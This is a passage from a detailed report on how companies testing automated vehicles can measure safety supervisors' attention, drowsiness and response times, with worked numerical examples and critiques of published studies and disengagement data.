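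It also has to reclassify which regions of the cabin are related to driving. A consumer system would count a screen beside the steering wheel as unrelated, but on a test vehicle the same screen may show what the software has detected, and checking it briefly may be part of the supervisor's job. But a rule with different limits for different regions needs accurate tracking, and Seeing Machines concedes that telling driving-related regions from others is difficult.

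### The attention buffer

A rule that limits how long a single glance away can last misses the driver who looks away often but briefly. AttenD, an algorithm developed at the Swedish National Road and Transport Research Institute with the carmaker Saab, addresses this by keeping a running balance of time, called a **buffer**, that holds at most two seconds. The buffer drains in real time while the driver looks away and refills at the same rate when they look back, after a delay of a tenth of a second. If it reaches zero, the algorithm classifies the driver as distracted.

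Suppose a supervisor with a full buffer keeps glancing down at a phone for a second at a time, and looks up for half a second in between:

| Where the supervisor looks | For how long | Buffer afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Phone | 1.0 s | 1.0 s |
| Road | 0.5 s | 1.4 s |
| Phone | 1.0 s | 0.4 s |
| Road | 0.5 s | 0.8 s |
| Phone | 0.8 s | 0 |

Each half-second on the road restores only 0.4 seconds, because of the delay. The buffer runs out 3.8 seconds after the supervisor first looked down, during the third glance. By then the car has travelled about 50 metres at 30 miles per hour, and the supervisor has watched the road for one second. A three-second rule would have recorded nothing. If the supervisor had stared at the phone continuously, the buffer would have run out after two seconds.

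NHTSA notes that because drivers need to check the mirrors and speedometer, AttenD puts those glances in a separate category from glances unrelated to driving. But an important weakness of the basic algorithm for supervisors is that anyone looking straight ahead has a full buffer, however long ago they last looked elsewhere. A forward-looking buffer would have rated the shuttle operators in Linköping as excellent because they almost always looked ahead, but they skipped more than half of the rearward looks that researchers thought necessary.

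A later version, AttenD2.0, adds more buffers to address this kind of problem. On an on-ramp, for instance, drivers need to check the sides and mirrors more, so if someone keeps looking ahead, one buffer can run low while another stays full. This is a clear improvement for supervisors, but it requires the company to decide where a supervisor should look at each location, as the Linköping researchers did by hand for six places on one short route.

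### Comparing gaze with the traffic

A test vehicle already detects the road users around it, which most ordinary cars do not. In 2023, the Sydney researchers used this to study whether the person behind the wheel was looking at what the car had detected.

Seven people took turns as safety driver, completing 25 laps of a fixed route through city streets. The analysis focused on one T-junction, where the car turned from a moderately busy street into one with heavy traffic and many pedestrians. For each vehicle or pedestrian detected, the software checked whether the safety driver's head pointed towards it. An object in the middle of the estimated field of view counted fully, and one in a narrow band at the edge counted half.

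The researchers then grouped the laps using k-means, a clustering method that puts cases with similar numbers together without needing examples sorted in advance. They labelled one group of 15 laps "regular" attention and another of 10 laps "low". In traffic made up almost entirely of vehicles, people in the low group looked towards no more than 20% of the detected vehicles, while those in the regular group looked towards 30 to 60%.

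All seven people were in the regular group on their first lap. Four were in the low group on the second lap, and three on the third. The researchers interpreted this as automation complacency. They may be right, but people also look around less once they know a junction, and three laps are not enough to distinguish the two explanations. The decline also did not continue from the second lap to the third.

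The more serious problem is that *Classification of Safety Driver Attention During Autonomous Vehicle Operation* gives no accuracy figure. Calculating one would have required an independent judgement of who was attentive on each lap, which the study's design did not include. Instead, the paper reports that its measure agrees with earlier research on complacency. But k-means set to find two groups will find two, even among seven people who are all watching carefully or all daydreaming.

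The details also raise doubts. In one case the car detected only one pedestrian, only once, which may have been an error, and the person being assessed got credit for observing 100% of pedestrians. The software had no map, so it could not distinguish someone about to cross from someone standing on the pavement, or a parked car from a moving one. It also considered only objects within 15 metres ahead of the car. This makes sense for a slow turn, but at 30 miles per hour the car covers that distance in just over a second.

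Even a much better version would share one limitation. The list of things the supervisor should look at comes from the car's own detection software, and the supervisor is there partly because that software misses things. If the car fails to detect a pedestrian, the pedestrian isn't on the list, so watching or ignoring them doesn't change the supervisor's score, even though this is when the supervisor's attention matters most. A company could fix this afterward by having people, or slower and more thorough software, review the recording and mark what was really there.

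### Signs of drowsiness

The usual eye measure for drowsiness is PERCLOS, the percentage of time in which the eyelids cover at least 80% of the pupil. Blinks also get slower and longer as people tire. The camera that tracks gaze can also measure both, so they cost little extra.

Favaro and colleagues describe a five-level scale on which trained observers rate video of the supervisor's face and body. A slightly drowsy person has longer glances and slower blinks. A moderately drowsy person rubs their face or shifts about to stay awake, or else goes quiet and stares at fixed points. Eye closures of two seconds or more mark someone as very drowsy, and closures of more than four seconds as extremely drowsy. A very drowsy supervisor could therefore have their eyes closed for the whole two seconds allowed in the van example, so to keep testing safe, a company has to act when a supervisor is moderately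 drowsy.

The observers in this arrangement work remotely and watch two camera feeds. When the automatic system flags a supervisor, several observers rate the video independently, without knowing whether the supervisor was flagged or selected for a routine check. If they knew, they would probably see sleepiness wherever the software had reported it, and their agreement would be weak evidence that the software was right. Favaro and colleagues also recommend testing observers on videos with established ratings and regularly checking how closely they agree with each other.

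Waymo tried relying on the colleague in the passenger seat to notice and report a supervisor's tiredness, and found several problems. The colleague sits to the side and faces forward, so they can't see the supervisor's face properly, and they may be busy with other work. People also took some pride in not appearing tired in front of a colleague, and were reluctant to report someone they liked. Some supervisors stopped monitoring their own tiredness because they assumed the other person would say something.

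Favaro and colleagues also recommend that supervisors rate their own sleepiness in short surveys at the start of a drive and after breaks, using the same nine-point scale as the Linköping researchers. They suggest that anyone who gives a rating of 6, "some signs of sleepiness", or higher take a break and then repeat the survey. These surveys work only if people answer honestly, and a company that uses them to judge performance gives tired people a reason to claim they are alert. Favaro and colleagues therefore want to keep the self-ratings out of any formal assessment and use them to spot patterns and check the automatic system. For example, if a supervisor reports feeling sleepy at 3 p.m., the camera data from just before then should show signs of sleepiness.

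### Hands, feet and signals from the body

A supervisor may notice a problem at once and still lose time because their hands are in their lap or their feet are tucked under the seat. Sensors in the steering wheel can detect touch, a second camera can record the feet and pedals, and pressure sensors in the seat can show whether someone is sitting upright, all without the supervisor wearing anything. Hand and foot position mostly show how soon someone could act after deciding to. They are weak evidence that the supervisor would notice a problem, because a person's mind can wander while their hands are on the wheel.

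Position data are easy to turn into a rule, such as keeping both hands within reach of the wheel and the right foot over the brake. But holding a foot above a pedal for a long time is tiring, so a company that enforces the posture strictly may get supervisors who are physically ready but more fatigued.

Physiological signals reflect the supervisor's internal state more directly. Electrodes can record brain activity from the scalp and heart activity from the chest, and skin sensors can measure sweating and temperature. The Sydney researchers, summarising earlier reviews, describe these methods as effective but expensive and intrusive, and note that the signals vary between individuals. A heart rate that indicates drowsiness in one supervisor may be normal in another, so the company needs a baseline for each person.

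Brain signals might reveal states that no camera can. Favaro and colleagues mention research on "local sleep", in which parts of the brain, possibly including some involved in movements such as steering, go into a sleep-like state while the person is awake. Someone in that condition could have open eyes and a normal gaze. But few people would agree to wear scalp electrodes at work every day for months, and those who did might fiddle with them or behave differently. It seems more sensible to use electrodes in a short study with volunteers, to find out which camera measures match the brain signals well enough for daily use.

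Cameras are also intrusive. They are comfortable, but they film an employee's face for the whole working day. If supervisors come to see the footage as a way of catching them out, they have reason to hide tiredness, and the company loses the self-reports it needs to check the cameras.

### A supervisor lost in thought

Daydreaming is the hardest lapse to detect because it looks like good supervision. A daydreaming supervisor sits upright with open eyes, facing the road. They never look away, so the glance rule records no lapse and the buffer stays full. The drowsiness measures also miss it because the supervisor's eyelids are normal.

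Gaze concentration is the main clue to whether a supervisor is attentive, but it is ambiguous. A supervisor whose mind is wandering and one who is concentrating hard can both spend 95% of a minute looking at the road centre. On an empty, straight road there may be nothing else worth looking at, and a supervisor who suspects that the car is about to do something odd will also stare at one spot. The measure works better where supervisors need to look to the side, such as at a busy crossing, because an empty road can't explain a fixed gaze there.

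Another option is to ask the supervisor questions. Favaro and colleagues describe voluntary spoken prompts that the car issues when the supervisor has had little to do for a while. The supervisor might answer a question about the current driving conditions by pressing a particular button on the steering wheel. A missed or wrong answer can lead to a second prompt, and another miss can bring in support staff, who may talk to the supervisor, start watching the video or suggest a break. Supervisors who have recently missed prompts or answered slowly may get prompted more often.

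The prompts are meant mainly to keep supervisors engaged, but they also provide data that a camera can't, because a supervisor must have taken in the traffic to answer a question about it. It might be even better to ask what the car is about to do, since the job depends on knowing what the car should do next and noticing when it does something else.

However, a prompt interrupts the inattention it is supposed to detect. A supervisor who was daydreaming a second earlier may hear the question, look up and answer correctly. Response time helps a little, but a slow answer may also mean that the supervisor was dealing with something more important. Supervisors must be free to ignore any prompt when safety requires it, so a company should check the video before it counts a missed prompt as a lapse. Prompts also improve alertness only briefly, according to the research that Favaro and colleagues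 cite, so they have to be repeated. If they come at regular intervals, experienced supervisors will learn to expect them, which is why Waymo may vary the timing.

### Counting false alarms and misses

Before relying on any of these systems, a company needs to know how often the system flags people who are fine and how often it misses people who aren't. Crash records are little help. *Driver Fatigue and Attention Monitoring*, from the British transport research organisation TRL, says that police listed fatigue as a factor in 3.3% of fatal collisions and distraction in 6.4%, and that both figures are almost certainly too low because these causes are hard to identify afterwards. American estimates vary widely. Favaro and colleagues cite an official estimate that drowsiness accounted for about 2.5% of fatal crashes, and another that fatigue contributes to more than 20% of highway crashes of all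 kinds.

To check the monitoring software, the company needs observers to judge from video whether the supervisor was attentive, without knowing what the software concluded. False alarms are easier to find than misses, because the observers only need to watch the clips that the software flagged. Misses are scattered among thousands of clips that it did not flag. The routine checks in Waymo's framework can help find them, because those checks include supervisors whom the software did not flag.

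Suppose the software flags 200 one-minute clips as drowsy, and the observers confirm 60 of them. The other 140 are false alarms, or 70% of all flags. Another 10,000 clips go unflagged. The observers watch 500 of these, picked at random, and find 2 drowsy ones, which suggests about 40 among all 10,000. The software therefore catches 60 of about 100 drowsy clips.

Most of the software's flags are false alarms because alert clips are far more common than drowsy ones, not because it often misjudges alert people. It wrongly flagged 140 of roughly 10,100 alert clips, or 1.4%. Supervisors may still learn to disregard an alarm that is usually wrong.

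The estimate of misses is also very rough. If reviewers find 2 drowsy clips in a sample of 500, the full set could contain anywhere from about 5 to about 145, so the software's detection rate could be anywhere from 30% to 90%. A company that wants a more precise figure has to pay people to watch many more hours of footage of mostly alert supervisors.

Public data could spare companies some of this work. Heavy Duty Trucking, a trade magazine, reports that a project on automated trucks has released driver monitoring datasets from three kinds of operation, along with video, radar and other recordings. The Virginia Tech Transportation Institute hosts them. Professionals riding in automated trucks resemble safety supervisors more closely than commuters do. But a monitoring system's error rates depend on the cabin, the camera's position and the people in the seat, so a good result on this data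 justifies testing the system in the company's own vehicles but doesn't replace that test.

Standards are developing mainly around private cars. ISO's technical specification *Road vehicles — Driver readiness and intervention management* (2025) covers Level 2 features, and a test operator can borrow its terms and its approach to validation. But a system that satisfies a rating programme for private cars has only been shown to classify ordinary driver behaviour under that programme's rules. It may not be able to tell whether a professional is still attentive after four months of watching a vehicle that almost never makes a mistake. Favaro and colleagues acknowledge that most of the research on their own countermeasures concerns tasks other than monitoring advanced automation.

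### How long a stint should last

Companies can use attention data to decide how long a supervisor should watch before someone else takes over or everyone takes a break. *Road Testing Safety Metrics (Metrics Episode 3)* points out that some companies use two-hour shifts. Those might suit people who are driving, but decades of data suggest that people who supervise automation need shorter shifts, "maybe only 30 minutes". By the post's standard, a company can still use two-hour shifts if it has data showing that they are acceptable.

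Google's early trial seems to support short stints. Sessions of more than 30 minutes were six times as likely to contain incautious behaviour as sessions of less than 15 minutes, at 66% against 11%. But part of the gap arises because longer sessions give people more time to do something incautious. If 11% of 15-minute sessions contain a lapse and lapses are equally likely at any moment, 37% of one-hour sessions will contain one, and sessions must last about two hours and twenty minutes for the share to reach 66%. If the short sessions averaged only ten minutes, that length falls to just over an hour and a half. So unless the longer sessions were very long, people probably did get worse as time went on, but by much less than a factor of six.

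A company can avoid this problem by measuring the rate of lapses in each part of a stint. Suppose it decides in advance which mirrors and side roads a supervisor has to check at certain places on a route, and records over a few hundred stints how many of those checks take place. These results are invented:

| Minutes since the supervisor started | Required checks made |
|---|---|
| 0–15 | 93% |
| 15–30 | 88% |
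| 30–60 | 84% |
| 60–90 | 82% |
| 90–120 | 75% |

Stints should last 30 minutes if the company requires at least 85%, and can last 90 minutes if it accepts 80%. The limit depends on the required level as well as the data, so the company has to set that level before looking at the table and justify it in its safety case. Otherwise, it will be tempted to pick the level that fits its existing schedule.

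Such a table can understate the decline in attention, because a well-run programme encourages tired supervisors to stop early. Those still watching after 90 minutes are mostly people who were not tired, so the later rows show a milder decline than they would if everyone had continued. To correct for this, the company can compare each supervisor's early and late periods, and report how many stints ended early and why. It should also vary the route and the starting time. Otherwise the last half-hour might always fall on the same quiet road or in the sleepy part of the afternoon.

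Attention that stays level throughout a shift may still be poor. The Linköping operators checked behind the shuttle about as rarely in their first hour as in their last. A company that looked only for a decline would have concluded that their shifts were short enough and missed the infrequent checks. Shortening shifts also has limits. If most of the decline in vigilance comes in the first 15 minutes, as *Underload on the Road* reports, even a 30-minute stint leaves a supervisor at the lower level for half the time. Shorter stints also mean more changes of supervisor, and each new person needs time to become aware of the surrounding traffic.

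The limit a company chooses applies only to the software it tested at the time. Favaro and colleagues criticise existing guidance for suggesting that people who test late-stage prototypes may need less specialised training than those who test early ones. Supervisors of late-stage prototypes have less to do, so they may well be more prone to fatigue and complacency. A company should therefore measure the curve again after any update that makes the car noticeably smoother.

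### Looking without being ready to act

In the test-track experiments by Victor and colleagues, drivers crashed into objects while looking at them and with their hands on the wheel. Favaro and colleagues conclude from this that measures of engagement should include what they call cognitive control, or understanding the need for action, as well as whether a person is looking at the threat or holding the wheel. Cameras and steering-wheel sensors record gaze and hand contact well, but it is much harder to record whether someone has understood that they need to act.

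Attention data is therefore better evidence that supervision was missing than that it was effective. If the log shows that a supervisor looked at their phone for four seconds, the company can count those seconds as time without supervision. A log of perfect attention all day rules out phones and sleep, but the company still doesn't know whether the supervisor would have braked for the van or waited for the car to do it.

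A company can check whether its attention scores are related to performance by comparing the scores from the minute before each intervention with how quickly and smoothly the supervisor responded. If low scores tended to come before late or clumsy responses, the scores are worth using on the many days when nothing happens. If supervisors with excellent scores were just as slow as the others, the cameras are measuring something that makes little difference to safety, and better cameras won't help. The check requires a fair number of interventions, so a company should do it early, while its software still makes enough mistakes.

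## Measuring how quickly the supervisor responds

A supervisor can watch the road attentively and still brake too late. Response latency and the time budget both start when the supervisor could first notice the hazard, but the budget ends at the last point where action can still prevent harm. This budget varies by failure, so a two-second response is fast enough for some failures and far too slow for others.

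### How much time the supervisor has

Suppose a test car is travelling at 45 mph, or 20.1 metres per second, when a stationary obstacle comes into view 49 metres ahead and the car doesn't slow. Hard braking slows the car by 7 metres per second every second, so it needs about 29 metres to stop once the brakes are on. If the supervisor brakes after 1.0 second, the car travels 20 metres before braking starts and stops in about 49 metres, just in time. If the supervisor takes 2.5 seconds, the car would need about 79 metres to stop, and it hits the obstacle at full speed before braking starts.

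| Braking starts after | Distance covered by then | Speed at the obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 s | 20 m | 0 |
| 1.5 s | 30 m | 27 mph |
| 2.0 s | 40 m | 38 mph |
| 2.5 s | obstacle already reached | 45 mph |

Half a second of extra delay turns a stop into a collision at 27 mph. For braking in a straight line towards something stationary, the budget is

*time budget = distance ÷ speed − speed ÷ (2 × deceleration)*

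The first term is how long the car would take to reach the obstacle without braking. The second is how long it would take to cover its stopping distance at its initial speed. Here they are 2.4 and 1.4 seconds, which leaves a budget of 1.0 second. At 30 mph, the same obstacle at the same distance would leave about 2.7 seconds. Testing at a lower speed can therefore gain more time than any plausible improvement in the supervisor. The Mineta Transportation Institute's simulator study *What Happens When Autonomous Vehicle Technology Fails?* also points to the importance of speed limits for automated vehicles that rely on a human as backup.

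The formula overestimates the time available to respond because it assumes full braking from the first instant. Drivers usually take a moment to go from touching the pedal to pressing it hard. If that delay is equivalent to 0.3 seconds of travel at full speed, the supervisor in the example has only 0.7 seconds to respond.

### The parts of a response

An operator can divide the supervisor's response into stages and look for a timestamp for each, because a single latency figure doesn't show how long each stage took.

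| Stage | Where the timestamp comes from |
|---|---|
| The hazard becomes visible | Forward camera |
| The supervisor's gaze reaches it | Eye tracker or face camera, matched with the forward camera |
| The supervisor recognises the problem | No direct record |
| The supervisor decides to act | No direct record |
| A hand or foot moves to the control | Cabin and pedal cameras, touch sensors |
| The supervisor brakes or steers | Pedal and steering signals in the vehicle log |
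| The car slows or turns | Speed, acceleration and turning sensors |

Latency ends when the supervisor brakes or steers effectively. The car's response comes afterwards but must also fit into the available time. For a supervisor in a remote control room, network delay uses up part of that time. The cameras and the vehicle log need a common clock, since an offset of a few tenths of a second could be longer than some of the stages being measured.

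Recognition and decision happen in the supervisor's head, so an operator can only infer them. In *Driver conflict response during supervised automation*, Pipkorn, Victor and colleagues (2021) tried to estimate when recognition happened, using video from the track experiments in which some drivers hit a stationary car or garbage bag. They marked by hand the first frame in which the driver seemed to recognise that something unexpected was happening, for example by changing expression, fixing their gaze or stretching their neck. They also marked the first touch of the wheel and the start of steering, and took the start of braking from a pedal signal. The cameras recorded 20 to 30 frames a second, so the video was accurate to about a twentieth of a second, though judging when a face first looks surprised is presumably much less exact.

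Drivers reacted with surprise earlier to the stationary car than to the smaller garbage bag. This gave them more time to think, but they apparently didn't act any sooner, since they put their hands on the wheel and steered at similar times in both cases. An operator who measured only when drivers started steering would have seen no difference between the two objects.

A rule that required some drivers to keep their hands on the wheel made no difference to how they responded either, which suggests that getting the hands into place does not account for most of the latency. Pipkorn and colleagues cite an earlier analysis in which 77% of the drivers who crashed said they had not realised that they needed to act, or had realised it too late. For those drivers, the delay lay somewhere between seeing the object and deciding to act. From recordings, an operator can only measure recognition and decision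 together, as the time between the first look at the hazard and the first movement towards a control.

Simulator experiments suggest that people also make a different kind of decision when time is short. Zhang, Hong and colleagues (2025), in *Actual Achieved Gain and Optimal Perceived Gain*, had drivers respond to an automated system's suggestions, such as to avoid another car. With more than 3.5 seconds, drivers' choices came close to the best available, as judged by the benefits and risks that people assigned to each outcome. With less time, drivers tended to make a simple, cautious choice, such as avoiding a collision whatever the system suggested. That choice may be the right one in a test car, and a supervisor usually gets no suggestion to weigh up, so an operator can't adopt 3.5 seconds as the time a supervisor needs. But the finding does suggest that a supervisor with one or two seconds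 will do whatever comes most naturally, and that an operator should find out what that is.

### When to start the clock

When no alert marks the start of a takeover, the analyst has to choose a starting point, and that choice can change the measured response time by several seconds.

The car in the earlier example approaches a delivery van at 30 mph and normally begins to slow 40 metres before it. Suppose the van comes into view at 100 metres, the car fails to slow at 40 metres, a collision warning sounds at 25 metres, and the supervisor brakes at 20 metres. Braking could begin as late as 13 metres from the van and still stop the car in time.

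| Clock starts when | Latency | Time budget | Time to spare |
|---|---|---|---|
| The van comes into view | 6.0 s | 6.5 s | 0.5 s |
| The car fails to slow | 1.5 s | 2.0 s | 0.5 s |
| The warning sounds | 0.4 s | 0.9 s | 0.5 s |

The supervisor's latency for the same braking is 6.0 seconds if measured from when the van is 100 metres away, 1.5 seconds from the point where the car normally slows, and 0.4 seconds from the warning. The 1.5-second figure fits the definition best. At 100 metres the van is ordinary traffic that the car usually handles, so there is nothing yet to correct. Starting from the warning leaves out 1.1 seconds in which the car was already failing to slow and the supervisor had done nothing. But the 1.5-second figure requires knowing where the car normally slows, which may vary with the road, the traffic and the software version. An operator should write down its rule for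 choosing the start before anyone looks at the recordings, or analysts may choose the start that gives a better result.

The time to spare, which is the budget minus the latency, is the same in every row, so it is the safer figure to report when people could reasonably disagree about when to start measuring. Pipkorn and colleagues similarly counted backwards from the moment the car reached the object. Their drivers could first see the object about 11 seconds beforehand, then lost sight of it behind the car in front, and saw it fully again only about 2.5 seconds before reaching it. If a driver steered one second before reaching the object, the latency was about 10 seconds or 1.5 seconds, depending on which sighting counts, but the time to spare was one second either way.

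The time to spare can't fully replace latency as a measure. If a supervisor had half a second left, it doesn't show whether they were slow or the software gave them hardly any time.

An operator should use the video, not the software's log, to determine when the supervisor's response time starts. If the clock starts when the software registers a vehicle, a late detection makes the response time look shorter than it was. Wang and Zhou (2026), in *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving*, collected 16,446 takeovers by 364 people driving on real roads with Level 2 features. In 323 of the more dangerous takeovers, the car was closing rapidly on a vehicle ahead. In 97 of these, the vehicle ahead was clearly visible in the video, but the recorded signals registered it late, inconsistently or not at all.

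A further complication is that people seem to respond when the gap to an object is closing quickly relative to the size of the gap, an effect known as looming, rather than at a fixed interval after the object becomes visible. Researchers often measure this with time to collision, the gap divided by the closing speed. *Coming Back into the Loop* (Louw, Markkula and colleagues, 2017) cites research on crashes and near-crashes in manual driving in which most drivers reacted within a second of the time to collision falling to about five seconds. It also cites a simulator study in which drivers who had more time to take over took longer to do so.

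A long latency can mean that the hazard developed slowly and the supervisor sensibly waited. If one supervisor works on open highways and another on crowded streets, their average latencies will differ even if they are equally good. A fair comparison has to use similar hazards and give supervisors similar amounts of time to respond.

### When to stop it

The end of a response can also be hard to identify. Many logs record exactly when automated mode switched off, which is a convenient place to stop the clock, but the driver may already have begun to act by then. This happened in 65.6% of the takeovers by braking or steering that Wang and Zhou analysed. The median difference was 0.08 seconds, which an operator could ignore for most purposes. However, the difference depends on what triggers each system to disengage, so an operator needs to check it on its own vehicles.

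A bigger error arises when supervisors take control without doing anything about the hazard. Louw and colleagues put 75 people in a simulated automated car and hid the road from some of them with artificial fog. When the fog lifted, an alert told the drivers to check the road and decide whether to take over. In the critical cases, a car ahead braked hard three seconds later. Drivers who had seen less of the road took longer to switch off the automation, but they began to avoid the car ahead at about the same time as everyone else. Drivers' delay in starting to avoid the car, relative to how urgent the situation had become, predicted collisions, but their delay in taking control did not.

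A driver can respond to an alert by pressing a button or gripping the wheel without knowing what the problem is. Louw and colleagues conclude that designers should aim for early avoidance rather than fast takeover. Evaluators should therefore measure a supervisor's latency up to the moment they brake or steer in a way that helps.

A supervisor's first input may not help. In the Mineta Transportation Institute study, more than three-quarters of the drivers accelerated and steered after the automation failed, rather than braking. A third of those drivers believed afterwards that they had braked. Accelerating isn't always wrong, but an operator who counted any pedal movement as a response would record fast response times for some of these drivers, whether or not accelerating helped. Because drivers can misremember which pedal they pressed, the operator has to check the pedal log rather than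 rely on their accounts.

Even good braking takes time to reduce the risk of a collision. Wang and Zhou looked at 2,031 cases in which the car was still closing on a vehicle ahead when the system disengaged. In 78.5% of them, the time to collision fell lower in the five seconds after disengagement than in the five seconds before. When drivers braked, the average time to collision reached its lowest point about 1.2 seconds after disengagement. That delay also reflects the brakes and what the other vehicle did, so it isn't a human reaction time. An operator who analyses events only up to the moment of takeover would miss the most dangerous part of many of them.

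### Reaction times in California's records

The best-known response times for professional test drivers are about ten years old and come from reports that companies had to file in California. Dinges and Durisek (2019), in *Automated Vehicle Disengagement Reaction Time Compared to Human Brake Reaction Time*, note that early versions of the annual disengagement report required companies to state how long a driver took to assume manual control. According to *Automated Vehicle Crash Sequences* (2021), only the reports from 2015 to 2017 include this time.

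The California DMV measured response time from when the vehicle alerted the test driver to a technology failure to when the driver took manual control. Dixit, Chand and Nair (2016), in *Autonomous Vehicles*, analysed the first reports, which covered September 2014 to November 2015. Only Google and Mercedes-Benz gave precise times. Other companies that reported times gave upper limits, such as "less than one second", which can't be used to study how response times are distributed. For system failures, Google's drivers averaged 0.83 seconds across 165 cases, and Mercedes-Benz's averaged 0.84 seconds across 487 cases.

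*Hands Off the Wheel in Autonomous Vehicles?* (Banerjee, Jha and colleagues, 2018) used a larger set of California records, with 5,328 disengagements by 144 vehicles over 1,116,605 miles. Not all of these disengagements had a recorded reaction time. Banerjee and colleagues reported an average of 0.82 seconds for test drivers, compared with 1.09 seconds for drivers of ordinary cars, and concluded that test drivers have to be as alert as ordinary drivers.

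These averages agree well, but they don't show that test drivers respond to hazards in under a second. Dixit and colleagues point out that the measured time leaves out perception, because the clock starts only once the vehicle has alerted the driver. An ordinary driver usually has to notice a hazard before braking for it. The clock also stops when the driver takes manual control, which the fog experiment showed can happen well before any useful action. Cases where the driver never took over had no takeover time to report.

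Google averaged about one disengagement every 900 miles and Mercedes-Benz about one per mile, yet their drivers responded equally fast on average. This suggests that supervisors don't respond more slowly to alerts when failures are rare. But the worry about rare failures is mainly that supervisors won't notice them without an alert. The California response times can't be used to test this, since they cover only failures that the car detected itself.

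Dixit and colleagues found that reaction times rose as each company accumulated miles, which they attribute to growing trust. The correlations were 0.12 for Mercedes-Benz and 0.16 for Google, so mileage accounted for less than 3% of the variation in reaction times. Drivers, routes and software may also have changed over those months. The result is consistent with the theory of complacency, but it is weak evidence for it.

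In simulators, people often take much longer to respond to an alert. Autoblog (2017) describes an experiment in which drivers watching the road took the wheel between about 2 and 26 seconds after a prompt, with a median of 4.56 seconds. The median for drivers reading a newspaper was 6.06 seconds. At 70 mph, the slowest driver would have travelled about half a mile before taking the wheel. Wang and Zhou, who cite the same experiment, describe its takeovers as noncritical, so participants had little reason to hurry.

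The gap between 0.83 and 4.56 seconds mostly reflects different tasks. California's test drivers were trained, were supposed to be watching, and knew that an alert meant a failure. The simulator participants were ordinary drivers in a situation that wasn't urgent. Neither group had to respond to a silent software failure, as a supervisor does. An operator that needs a response time for silent failures has to measure it on failures of its own software.

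### The slow responses matter most

A supervisor's average response time can look good even when some responses are too slow to prevent a crash. Suppose two supervisors each respond to 100 similar failures and have 2 seconds to respond to each one. The first always takes between 1.2 and 1.8 seconds, with a mean of 1.5. The second takes 0.8 seconds in 90 cases and 4 seconds in the other 10, which gives a mean of 1.1. The second supervisor has a lower mean and a lower median (0.8 seconds), despite responding too late 10 times when the first was never late.

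Real reaction times have a long tail of slow responses. Mercedes-Benz's reaction times had a mean of 0.84 seconds and a standard deviation of 0.90 seconds. Since nobody can react in less than zero seconds, some drivers must have taken far longer than average. Alexander Eriksson and Neville Stanton, who ran the newspaper experiment, argued that because of this tail, researchers should report the full distribution and not just a typical value.

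The most useful single measure of a supervisor's speed is the share of hazardous failures they responded to within the time budget. The operator calculates this budget separately for each event, because a 1.5-second response may be early in one case and far too late in another. The operator should also report the slow end of the distribution, such as the response time that only 5% of responses exceed. It should state the number of events used to calculate that figure, because with 20 responses the figure depends almost entirely on the slowest one or two.

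An operator should also report each type of failure separately, because some are much less forgiving of delay. Chen, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Interventions against Adversarial Patches in an Open-Source Driver Assistance System*, show this in a simulation of a driver-assistance system for private cars. They artificially induced two kinds of fault, one that made the car steer wrongly and one that made it misjudge the distance to the vehicle ahead. They then varied the reaction time of a simulated driver:

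| Driver's reaction time | Steering accidents prevented | Following-distance accidents prevented |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 s | 77.5% | 53.3% |
| 3.5 s | 40.0% | 41.7% |

The extra 2.5 seconds lowered the rate by 37.5 percentage points for steering faults and about 12 for following-distance faults. A car that steers wrongly can leave its lane very quickly, whereas a shrinking gap often leaves more time to react. The rates did not fall smoothly at the settings in between, so the exact sizes of these drops are not very reliable. The simulated driver always reacted after a fixed time, so the simulation can only show how much delay these particular faults allow, not how fast people respond to them. A supervisor who responds fast enough for late braking may still be too slow when the car swerves, and the overall figures won't show this if most of the operator's data come from late braking.

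### Failures without a response

A supervisor who never responds has no response time to measure. In a study by Pipkorn and colleagues, some drivers hit the object without ever putting their hands on the wheel. The average time to touch the wheel therefore leaves out the drivers who performed worst.

Averaging latency over only the failures that got a response can make a supervisor who is getting worse look better. Suppose a supervisor responds to 80 failures in 1 second each and 20 in 3 seconds each, for a mean of 1.4 seconds. A few months later, they still respond to 80 in 1 second each but don't respond to the other 20, so their mean latency drops to 1.0 second.

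When a supervisor does not respond to an alert, the operator can identify this from the log. *Developing safety metrics for human-system interaction in heavy-duty automated vehicles* (Cosmin-Spanoche, 2024) proposes reporting the share of alerts that a safety driver did not act on, along with takeover time. A failure that triggers no alert may leave no trace in the log, so the operator has to find such cases by reviewing recordings and count them as missed interventions before drawing conclusions about latency.

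Measurements of response time need to include cases where the supervisor didn't respond, without inventing a response time for them. If the car corrected itself after 1.5 seconds and the supervisor had done nothing, we know only that their latency would have been more than 1.5 seconds. Statisticians call such a case censored. The Kaplan–Meier method, which medical researchers use for patients who leave a study early, can handle censored cases. Wang and Zhou use it for a related problem, estimating how long a dangerous approach takes to resolve when some recordings lose track of the vehicle ahead.

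Suppose a supervisor faces ten failures and responds to six of them within 1 second. In two others, the car corrects itself at 1.5 seconds, before the supervisor responds. The supervisor responds to the ninth at 2 seconds, and the tenth ends in a collision at 3 seconds with no response.

All seven responses came within 2 seconds, but the Kaplan–Meier estimate also counts the failures that ended before the supervisor responded. After 1 second, four failures, or 40%, were still unanswered. Two of these ended before 2 seconds without a response. The supervisor answered one of the two still in progress at 2 seconds, so the method halves the 40% and estimates that 20% of responses would take longer than 2 seconds. In effect, this assumes that the two failures that ended early would have gone like the two that continued.

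That assumption may be wrong. Cars probably correct themselves more often in mild situations, where the supervisor had good reason to wait, and the method would then overestimate the supervisor's response time. Or the supervisor may have been looking at a phone in both cases. The operator should check the video of each one, and with only ten events, it should list them all.

### Takeovers that come too early

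Latency is also hard to measure when a careful supervisor intervenes before any failure. If the supervisor in the van example brakes 60 metres away, they do so 1.5 seconds before the car would normally begin to slow. Their latency, measured from the point of failure, is minus 1.5 seconds, but the car had not yet failed and nobody knows whether it would have.

If an operator records precautionary takeovers as response times of zero, the average falls quickly. Ten real responses averaging 1.8 seconds, combined with ten precautionary takeovers, would give a mean of 0.9 seconds. The supervisor would then seem twice as fast in an emergency as they really are.

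Precautionary takeovers are probably common. Dixit and colleagues describe how companies in the early California tests told their drivers to take control as often as they felt necessary, including for comfort. Many takeovers aren't responses to anything the system did wrong. Wang and Zhou kept 6,206 of their 16,446 takeovers, leaving out unclear cases and those in which the driver wanted to turn, change lanes or stop at a light. An operator has to sort its own takeovers in the same way before it calculates latency.

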